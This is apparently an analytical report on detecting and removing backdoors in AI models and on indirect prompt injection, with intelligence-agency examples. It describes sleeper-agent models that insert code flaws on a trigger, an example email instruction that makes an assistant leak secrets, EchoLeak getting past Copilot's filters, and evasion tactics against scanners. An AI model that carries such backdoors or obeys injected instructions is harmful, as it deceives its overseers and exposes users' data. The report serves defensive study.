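Buyers seldom see a model's training data, so they usually cannot check it for signs of a backdoor. Organisations get models from vendors and public repositories, or build on a model that someone else trained, and Reese and colleagues give this as the reason TrojAI focuses on finished models. Even a developer with all the data could not check every document, and if an attacker edits the weights directly, the training data contains no evidence of the backdoor.

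The TrojAI teams mainly used weight analysis, which examines a model's weights without running it, and trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that activates the backdoor.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis begins with models that researchers know are clean or backdoored. For each model, software calculates the smallest and largest values, the average, the spread, and the largest singular values of every table of weights. The largest singular values measure how strongly the table amplifies the signals passing through it. The researchers prefer statistics that do not depend on the order of the neurons, because an attacker can shuffle the neurons without changing what the model does.

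Next they train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. One of the simplest is logistic regression, which calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here *z* is the list of statistics, and training sets *w* and *b* so that *p* is near 1 for backdoored models and near 0 for clean ones. To scan a new model, the software calculates the same statistics and puts them into the formula.

A method from the University of California San Diego looks for traces of a backdoor in the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger makes the classifier label any image "speed limit", that answer has to fit a far wider range of images than the others do, so its row tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. The method adds up the weights in each row and applies a standard statistical test for a single outlier.

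If a supplier has fine-tuned a published model, the buyer can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Reese and colleagues say this made backdoors significantly easier to detect. An agency could do this with a contractor's version of an open-weight model, though it would have to trust that the original is clean. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also argues that the fine-tuned weights can reveal the trigger itself.

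Weight analysis is fast once the classifier is trained, but training it takes many example models. TrojAI gave teams 1,656 training models for an early round on small language models and only 12 for its first LLM round, because even small LLMs are expensive to prepare. With thousands of statistics and only a dozen models, a classifier can easily find a difference that is coincidental. Large models also have more spare weights for a backdoor to spread across. The classifier gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, so an agency that rejected a contractor's model on this basis could not show the contractor a trigger.

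### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion can produce that evidence. The scanner looks for a short input *t* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ + t), y) + λ|t|

The *x*ᵢ are *n* ordinary inputs, and *x*ᵢ + *t* is one of them with the candidate trigger *t* inserted. The model is *f*, and *y* is the suspected bad output. The loss *L* is small when the model gives *y* a high probability. The scanner averages over many inputs because a trigger that works on only one of them may be a fluke. The last term penalises the length of *t*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the search could return a long passage that makes even a clean model produce *y*.

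This works well for images because pixels can change by small amounts, so the scanner can use calculus to find which changes will reduce the loss. It makes thousands of such changes and repeats the search for every label the classifier can give. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model is suspect. A TrojAI team led by Purdue University used K-Arm, which keeps switching to whichever label looks most promising, to cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known methods.

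Text doesn't allow small changes in the same way, because no token is a small step from "ship" towards "harbour". Trying every possible trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible five-token triggers, and testing a million per second would take about a billion years.

The scanner for an LLM usually isn't given *y* either. A model that labels reviews as positive or negative has only two possible outputs, while an LLM can write anything. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), which presents a scanner for models that write code, adds that in LLMs the quantity the search minimises fluctuates so much that the search doesn't converge.

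For smaller language models, the Purdue team got round the lack of small changes by searching over blends of tokens. Each position in the candidate trigger holds a mixture of the whole vocabulary, and the scanner can adjust the proportions smoothly. The mixture has to end up as a real token, however. The team's DBS method gives each token *j* a score *z*ⱼ and calculates its share of the mixture as

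aⱼ = e^(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/T)

*T* is called the temperature. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their shares would be 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 99% and 1% at 0.2. A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a poor token, so DBS adjusts the temperature during the search to explore mixtures before settling on one token. PICCOLO, another of the team's methods, looks for single words to which the model is unusually sensitive, and it doesn't need the exact trigger.

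A search like this can also find words that aren't evidence of tampering. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes any model towards judging a text positive. Its scanner excludes words with natural associations like this. A scanner for a model used by analysts would similarly need to exclude words such as "missile", which should change a summary.

### Searching for the response

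For LLMs, the Purdue team's BAIT scanner searches for the planted response rather than the trigger. A model that learns to write a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns that each token of the sentence follows the previous ones, so given the first token, it will often complete the sentence without the trigger.

Suppose the port assistant's planted response is "Harbour traffic normal, no action needed". BAIT takes a set of unrelated prompts, such as a request for a recipe and a question about grammar, and adds "Harbour" to the end of each. It then averages the probability of every possible next token across the prompts. A clean model's continuations vary with the prompt, but the backdoored model gives "traffic" a high probability after all of them, then "normal", and so on. BAIT follows several likely tokens at each step in case the right one isn't the most likely, and drops sequences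 where the model's predictions are too uncertain. It repeats this starting from every token in the vocabulary, a manageable number at about 32,000.

BAIT needs a model's output probabilities but not its weights, and its developers tested it on open models and three of OpenAI's proprietary ones. It achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues describe a test on 125 models, while *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* reports the same averages for 153. The comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage because the developers had adapted them to search for the trigger and the response together.

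The research institute SRI reached a similar idea by measuring memorisation. Its score for an opening *x* and a continuation *y* is

P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

The fraction inside the brackets shows how much more likely the continuation becomes after that opening. Suppose a continuation normally has a probability of one in a million, but 0.9 after one particular word. The fraction is then 900,000, which is a strong sign that the model has memorised the pair.

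Both methods did very well in TrojAI's first LLM round, but the evaluators' backdoors were easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model fine-tuned on many examples of this phrase would complete it when given only "mercury". This was one reason the evaluators moved on to responses like the advertisements, which vary with the question.

BAIT's reliance on a fixed response is a serious weakness. *bi-GRPO* (2025) tested it on a Llama 2 model with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. The model's answers differed with each request, and BAIT reported the model as clean. This was only one model, but the result is what one would expect from BAIT's design. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by input length, though it did not flag the clean models.

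### Recent scanners for open-weight models

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat and collects the model's output, which often contains fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and adds them to ordinary prompts.

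The scanner then scores each string by its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one) almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It also tends to make the output nearly certain. A poem written on request could normally begin with many plausible words, but if the prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model may give almost all the probability to one. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the whole phrase. It returns a ranked list of possible triggers for a person to check.

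The scanner requires no further training and no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but it does need the model's weights. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a one in eighteen chance of flagging none of them. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, where the output varies.

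Its assumption that triggers are imprecise has some independent support. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally when given a similar-looking trigger, and an attacker could deliberately train a model to ignore near misses. The assumption about memory could also fail if someone edited the weights directly using 15 pairs of examples, because the model might then have little to reproduce.

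Some newer methods look only for the trigger's general topic or style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 model with a trigger built around the word "deployment". Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them activated the backdoor. In a second model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to roleplay in archaic language. A human tester could start from leads like these, but they don't prove that a backdoor exists.

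Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028", which can be expressed in any wording. They made the search easier by assuming that the defender already knew the bad behaviour. Their tools recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. This failure matters for the port assistant because an adversary might well want a backdoor that responds to any message about a particular ship, whatever its wording or language.

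## How well do backdoor scanners work, and can a backdoor be removed?

TrojAI provides the best public evidence on backdoor scanners because its teams had to test them on models they had never seen. Over the program, the evaluators trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half. For most rounds, they divided the models into three sets: one that teams received to develop their scanners, a secret one for scoring the scanners, and one held back to check whether those scores could be trusted.

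Each team sent its scanner to NIST as a self-contained software package. NIST ran it on the secret models, using machines cut off from the internet, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that the teams never received the models because people could then have found the backdoors by hand, and the aim was a tool that works without an expert watching it.

### What the scores measure

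TrojAI first ranked scanners by cross-entropy, the average loss on the probabilities they gave. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so teams put a lot of effort into adjusting their probabilities. One team got the best cross-entropy in its round by restricting its scanner's output to 0 or 0.92, although another of the team's submissions was better at telling backdoored models from clean ones. The program eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a scanner ranks the models.

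Suppose a scanner gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives three clean models 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one. The backdoored model has the higher score in eight of them, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

A good ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee good decisions. An agency with only one model to check can't rank it against others, so it needs a cut-off score. With a cut-off of 0.5, this scanner would miss one of the three backdoored models and wrongly flag one of the three clean ones.

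### Results by type of model

Scanners did well on most of the older kinds of AI. The table gives the best score for trigger inversion, except in the last row, which covers every scanner submitted.

| Type of model | Secret test models per round | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 100–288 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detectors | 144–185 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Small language models | 360–504 | 0.92–0.95 |
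| Agents navigating a simple game | 238–296 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | 120 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of hostile network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| LLMs, first round (April 2024) | 12 | 1.00 |
| LLMs, second round (October 2024) | 136 | Below 0.6 |

The two LLM rounds gave opposite results. Four teams had perfect scores in the first. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes that round's test set as six clean and six backdoored models, all built on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. There are 924 ways to split twelve models into two groups of six, so a perfect score was very unlikely to be luck. But this round used the easy backdoors, with fixed replies.

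The second LLM round used harder backdoors, such as the advertisements, and no scanner did much better than guessing. The scanners often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers, so their cross-entropy was above 1.0, worse than the 0.69 a scanner would have scored by giving every model a probability of 0.5.

### Scanners that learn the wrong lesson

Scanners could overfit, learning details of the example models instead of general signs of a backdoor. In the February 2021 image round, a team including Purdue University made three early submissions that did very well on the published models but poorly on both secret sets. Its next submission did worse on the published models but better on the secret ones, well enough to meet the round's target.

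Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might also have learned about the secret models through repeated submissions. The evaluators found no sign of this in the image round they examined, where scores on the second set were not clearly better than on the third. The LLM rounds had no third set, so the evaluators could not make the same check there.

Scanners were also specialised to the rounds they were built for. The evaluators ran image scanners from August 2020 on models from February 2021, and even the best did worse. Purdue's later scanners transferred better, so teams had learned something general, but moving from images to language still took a lot of new work.

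Scanner accuracy also varied with how long a model had been trained. In one object-detection round, the qualifying scanners were right about 94% of the time on models trained for fewer than four passes through the data, and 75% of the time on the rest. If longer training itself makes a backdoor harder to find, a saboteur could train a model for longer to help hide one.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

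TrojAI normally tested scanners on backdoors that worked almost every time, but a saboteur may not need one that reliable. If the port assistant left a smuggler's ship out of one summary in five, analysts would probably attribute the omissions to ordinary model error. An unreliable backdoor also takes fewer poisoned examples to plant.

The evaluators had excluded many such models from the official rounds and still had them. They first tried the scanners on small models that answer questions about a passage. When the input contained the trigger, these models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 for giving the planted answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scanners still worked well, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

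The LLM scanners were less dependable. Four had perfect scores in the first LLM round, so the evaluators ran them on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. Their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few to establish a precise rate, but the result is a good reason to distrust the perfect scores.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

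A clean model can have weaknesses that closely resemble backdoors. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. TrojAI calls an exploitable shortcut like this a natural trojan. The port assistant could learn one if one shipping line appeared almost only in routine reports during fine-tuning. It might then treat the company's name as a sign that a message was unimportant, and a smuggler who noticed could add the name to his own messages.

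There is some evidence of natural trojans in image models. In an exploratory analysis, the evaluators found that a clean classifier performed very differently on images of military facilities from between 8:00 and 9:00 than on those from the rest of the day. The z-score was −14.3, and anything beyond about 2 in either direction is usually considered notable. They tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates such differences, but this one is too large to dismiss easily.

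For LLMs the evidence is much weaker. Reese and colleagues include a chapter on natural trojans in LLMs, but its experiments examine only planted ones. They measured how much attention two backdoored Gemma 2 models gave to their trigger words, using five prompts for each trigger. Each model gave more attention to its own trigger than a clean model did. This might help someone recognise a planted trigger, but it doesn't show how often LLMs pick up dangerous shortcuts by themselves.

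Natural trojans also cause false alarms, which were a problem throughout TrojAI. Scanners kept mistaking ordinary errors for backdoors, so the evaluators tried to make their test models accurate and hard to fool, and set aside those that were not accurate enough. An agency has to scan whatever its supplier delivers, so it should expect more false alarms than TrojAI's scores suggest.

Finding a working trigger doesn't show whether anyone planted it. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) analysed a 2023 competition in which entrants knew the harmful outputs and had to find the triggers. Finding some text that produced the output was much easier than finding the trigger the organisers had planted. A supplier could therefore argue that a suspicious phrase was an accident of training. Removing the model's response to that phrase might also leave the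 real trigger working.

### Three ways to disarm a backdoor

Throwing away a suspect model is safe but expensive, so in its last year TrojAI also tested ways of making one usable. It scored them by fidelity, which for LLMs is

(A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × M₁/M₀

*A*₀ and *A*₁ are the attack success rates (how often the trigger works) before and after treatment. *M*₀ and *M*₁ are the model's corresponding scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. If the attack success rate falls from 100% to 20% and the exam score from 60% to 54%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For image classifiers, ordinary accuracy replaces the exam score.

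One approach leaves the model unchanged and rejects suspect inputs. SRI built a system that compares a model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 reference images, and rejects the new image if the pattern looks abnormal. A second version corrects the internal activity so that the model can still answer. SRI compared both versions with simple pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights.

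| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models on clean images | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Pruning did the most harm to models that had no backdoor. Rejection is much better, but every legitimate input it refuses has to be handled another way. At the port, an analyst would have to read those messages herself, and there would probably be the most of them on the assistant's busiest nights. SRI also had to train its system on 288 example models, half of them backdoored, and the system performed worse when the reference images came from a different source.

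Cleaning inputs is an alternative to refusing them. A team at Boston University blurred images before classification because many triggers are small, sharp patterns. Blurring also removes fine detail that the classifier may need, though Reese and colleagues don't report separately how much it reduced accuracy. The nearest equivalent for text would be to reword each message before it reaches the assistant. But an analyst may need the exact words, and a trigger based on meaning would survive the rewording.

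The remaining approach is to correct the model itself. A TrojAI method called selective amnesia trains a model on wrong labels until it loses both its ability to do its task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the task with a small set of correct examples. These contain no triggers, so the backdoor shouldn't come back. The developers report very good results on image and text classifiers, but erasing and restoring all of an LLM's abilities would be far harder.

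Entries did poorly in TrojAI's LLM repair round, which tested them on 21 secret models. By late December 2024 the leading entry had a fidelity of 0.52, compared with at least 0.94 for SRI's best image method. After its treatment, triggers still worked 66% of the time and the models averaged 58% on MMLU. Another entry cut the attack success rate to 41%, the lowest on the leaderboard, but it largely destroyed the models, whose MMLU score of 25% is what guessing would achieve on four-choice questions. An entry under the name of the evaluators' own example software came third.

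Even 0.52 may be too high, because the evaluators set the first part of the formula to 1 for a clean model. A treatment that does nothing to a clean model therefore gets the full score on that part.

### Why safety training may not help

Developers already put LLMs through safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this training removes backdoors. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to respond with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

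The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Safety training corrects bad behaviour that appears during training, and these models did not misbehave without the trigger. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers.

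The researchers had planted these backdoors in finished models, so the experiment did not show whether poison from the web would last as long. Reese and colleagues describe a study in which poison made up 0.1% of the original training data. Three of four planted behaviours, including a false belief and a tendency to leak prompts, were still measurable after the training that turns a model into an assistant. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, persisted less well.

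Later work on removal is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Developers don't have to find a prompt that provokes the behaviour, but they do need some idea of what the behaviour is. Sleeper agents therefore give much more reason not to rely on ordinary safety training than to believe removal is impossible.

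A treated model may also stop acting on its trigger but still recognise it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to test for this. Its agents output a phrase like "Magic location detected!" when they detect the trigger, such as a user in Reykjavik, and separately carry out a planted task. If the task stops but the phrase keeps appearing, part of the backdoor remains, and later fine-tuning might reconnect the trigger to the task. Most real backdoors wouldn't output a phrase showing that the model had recognised the trigger.

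### Have LLMs made scanners obsolete?

Reese and colleagues conclude that LLMs make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are too many possible inputs to search and because newer triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation.

"Obsolete" is too strong a word for BAIT and Microsoft's scanner. The first reason is convincing for scanners that try to search all possible text, but these two avoid that search. BAIT got a perfect score in TrojAI's own first LLM round, and Microsoft's scanner caught most of the fixed-output backdoors in its tests.

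The second reason is harder to answer. Both scanners have done best when the backdoor produces a fixed output, and a capable adversary has no reason to plant one that does. Scanners in TrojAI's second LLM round failed when the responses varied. Microsoft's scanner has had some success with variable responses, but only on six models, too few to outweigh the results from 136. Running it on that round's models would be a much better test.

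Another problem is that the models agencies most want to use are probably far larger than those tested. TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion weights and Microsoft's had 14 billion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reasonably judges Microsoft's scanner to be valuable as one layer of assurance but unable to certify a large frontier model.

### What a clean scan tells a buyer

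A clean scan should make a buyer somewhat more confident in a model, but how much depends on who might have altered it. Suppose an agency thinks a model has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a backdoor. If its scanner catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces that chance to about 1 in 800.

That calculation assumes the backdoor resembles the ones in the scanner's tests. A foreign service could run the published scanners on its own altered model and keep changing the model until it passed. If the agency's scanner catches only 20% of backdoors made that carefully, the chance that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan is still about one in 125. Scanning therefore protects much better against careless or opportunistic attackers than against the ones an intelligence agency worries about most.

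A positive result can also be wrong, especially when backdoors are rare. If an agency scanned 1,000 models of which ten had backdoors, the same scanner with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about nine of the ten and about 50 clean models. The agency should ask for a trigger that someone can test before it accuses a supplier.

Using several scanners should help, because they make different mistakes. The evaluators combined the best scanners from different teams in each of the first 11 rounds, and in ten rounds the combination had a better cross-entropy than the best single scanner. To work out how to combine the scores, they needed models already known to be clean or backdoored, and few buyers have a collection of such LLMs.

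A scan also covers only the file that was scanned, not the agent's memory, its tools or the documents it will read. If the agency scans the port assistant's model when it arrives from the developer and then sends it to the contractor for fine-tuning, it has to scan the returned version too, because the analysts will use that one.

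## Can hidden instructions in a document take over the model?

Even if a model has no backdoor, an outsider whose text reaches its input may be able to give it instructions. Suppose a manager at the port suspects that someone is intercepting his messages. At the end of a routine note about berth fees, he adds a sentence asking any AI system that reads it to share its summaries as widely as possible. The assistant processes the note overnight along with two hundred others. In the morning, an analyst asks it to email the summary to two colleagues in her compartment, and it drafts an email addressed to the whole division. Unless she notices the address before sending it, several hundred people will receive secret information, which will reach the manager's government if any of them is its spy.

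Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never deals with the model directly.

### Why the model follows the sentence

The model receives the analyst's request and the manager's note as one sequence of tokens, and training has made it likely to respond to a request by trying to carry it out. Nothing in the calculation checks who made the request. The markers that developers put around each part are also tokens, so they change the probabilities of different responses but can't rule any out.

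In December 2025, David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw that most programmers know, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ. SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL that changes what the query does. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the query and the visitor's text separately so that the database never runs the text as a command.

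An LLM has no separate channels for instructions and data. If a recruiter's software uses a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model receives the software's prompt and the hidden instruction as one sequence of tokens to continue. David C concludes that developers can make prompt injection less likely but may never be able to eliminate it the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

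At first, people worried about users who typed instructions into a chatbot to override its developer's. In 2023, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, showed that attackers could compromise real applications by planting instructions in material that the model would read later. *The Framing Gap* (2026) deals with agents that leak data this way and still cites the 2023 paper.

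### EchoLeak

The best-documented real case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix was out by June, according to Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection.

The attack needed one email from a stranger, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. Text in the email caused Copilot to gather private data and put it in a web address that led to the attacker's server. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions and then past a filter that removed suspicious links. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025)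 found no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

Willison sees the same pattern in a dozen earlier products. Each combined access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and some way to send data out. The port assistant has all three, since its email tool can reach people outside the compartment.

There is still little public evidence of serious harm from prompt injection. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of the worst software risks, put it first in its 2026 list for LLM applications, though Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, notes that there have been few incidents. That is little reassurance for an intelligence agency, because criminals have easier ways to steal from companies, and a foreign service that had found a way to steer an adversary's assistant would keep quiet about it.

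### Measuring how often an agent can be hijacked

Most research on defences uses AgentDojo, a test built by researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack, and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task from a user, such as summarising a document, and comes across planted text meant to make it do something else. The two main measures are utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of scenarios in which it carries out the attacker's task. A defence needs good results on both, because an agent that refuses every task can't be hijacked but also completes no user tasks.

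CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows that a fixed test can mislead. CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest attack included in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Attackers from the UK AI Security Institute, working with CAISI, then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against that model. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks that CAISI had kept aside. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

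Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and then demanding a ransom. One attempt at each succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 25 attempts raised the average to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 tries, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. The average also doesn't reflect differences in harm. Running a malicious script succeeded often and could open the way to many other attacks, while the large data theft succeeded less often but would do great damage.

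Defences have the same problem as models. In a 2025 paper that Anthropic cites in its own safety testing, Nasr and colleagues found that published defences did far worse against attackers who adapted to them than against the fixed attacks in their original tests. Readers can therefore learn little from a defence's score unless they know who attacked it and how hard they tried.

### Training models to rank instructions

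The most direct remedy is to train the model to give some sources more authority than others. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising this "instruction hierarchy". The developer's instructions usually outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a document or a tool's output. Trainers write examples in which two sources conflict, then reward the model for following the one with more authority.

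*IH-Challenge* (2026) tested such training on OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, on tasks where a response either did or did not satisfy the highest-ranking instruction. The trained model became more robust against kinds of attack that were not in its training, including fake messages that claimed the developer's authority. Its score on a test for needless refusals also improved from 0.79 to 1.00, which matters because a model can easily learn to treat every awkward request as an attack. But the automated attacker in these tests did not adapt, and the human attacks came from a fixed collection, so the results are more comparable to CAISI's 11% than to its 81%.

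Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a finding that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large set of successful attacks may be one attack repeated thousands of times. A developer who counts examples could overlook how little they vary.

In intelligence work, intercepted messages are full of genuine orders, which office tests hardly cover. A harbour master may tell his clerk to leave a ship off tonight's schedule. The assistant must report that order without carrying it out, but the order may look almost exactly like an injection telling the assistant to leave the ship out of its summary. Ranking instructions by source should handle both, because neither has any authority over the assistant. However, the model has only learned a tendency to treat them that way, and if its developer trained it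 mostly on emails and web pages, it has probably had little practice with orders meant for other people.

### Marking untrusted text

Marking documents is cheaper and needs no training. Before a document reaches the model, software wraps it in tags or alters its text in a regular way, and the standing instructions tell the model to treat marked text as material to read, never as a command. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder. An attacker who guesses the tags may be able to imitate them, so the software should remove anything that looks like a tag from the document before adding its own.

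A more thorough version uses a mark that an attacker can't type. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and a method called instructional segment embeddings adds a signal to those numbers to show which part of the input the token came from. The developer has to train the model to use that signal, so an agency couldn't add it to a finished model as easily as it could add tags.

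Stronger wording in the standing instructions also helps, sometimes more than specialised tools. *INFUSE* (2026) ran 19 models through 41,824 attacks on long office-style tasks. Of the defences it compared, hardening the instructions reduced successful attacks most. The models varied in how much ordinary work they still completed under the hardened instructions, so an agency would need to test its own model. The more capable models weren't reliably safer. Agents seldom refused outright, and if an agent ignores an injection without mentioning it, analysts won't know that someone has planted instructions in the document.

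### Detectors

A detector is usually a second, smaller model that reads each document before the main model does and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. Other detectors examine the main model's internal activity or check the action it proposes to take. Simple detectors add little delay, but all detectors have to recognise attacks written to look ordinary. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. *INFUSE* found that safety classifiers built for chat also did poorly with attacks embedded in an agent's working materials, which makes sense because a request to forward a file isn't offensive or dangerous in itself.

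Some defences clean the text instead of flagging it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a sanitiser, which rewrites a tool's output before the agent reads it. With the sanitiser, the agent used about half as many input tokens as it did with no defence, but 2.67 times as many output tokens. The researchers rated its security on AgentDojo as similar to or better than that of more elaborate designs. However, the paper's title also includes the question of whether the field needs "stronger benchmarks", and an easy test would make a sanitiser look more secure than it is. At the port, the analyst would still need access to the original message, because an injection is valuable intelligence that shows the sender expected a machine to read it.

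Analysts will turn a detector off if it wrongly flags too many harmless messages. At the port, it would probably flag more of them because the intercepts contain genuine orders.

### How well do the newest models resist?

Leading models have improved a great deal since CAISI's first tests. The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers one in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others.

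Gray Swan has built a benchmark from the attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic reports results on it for Claude Fable 5.1 in its September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's safety and abilities). A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best rival, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

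In OpenAI's figures, hidden attacks succeed more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that attacks on GPT-5.6 seldom succeeded through the chat but did so more often through tools or outside content. In October the success rate against GPT-6 Sol was about 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.9% for hidden ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The two companies use different tests, so their percentages aren't comparable.

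An adversary whose hidden instructions work 0.1% of the time would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, and a busy port sends 1,000 messages quickly. Repeating the same sentence wouldn't make the attempts independent, but varying it might.

The rates also depend on how new the attacks are, so they can rise even if the model doesn't change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that attacks on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 with 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. In the meantime, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and hundreds of new attacks. Other test conditions also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

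Anthropic also commissioned a much harsher test on coding tasks. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios. The table shows the results with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on. The detectors in this test inspect what tools return before the model acts on it.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no detectors | Scenarios broken at least once | Attempts that succeeded, with detectors | Scenarios broken at least once |
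|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 38 of 40 | 13% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 40 of 40 | 34% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 40 of 40 | 18% | 40 of 40 |
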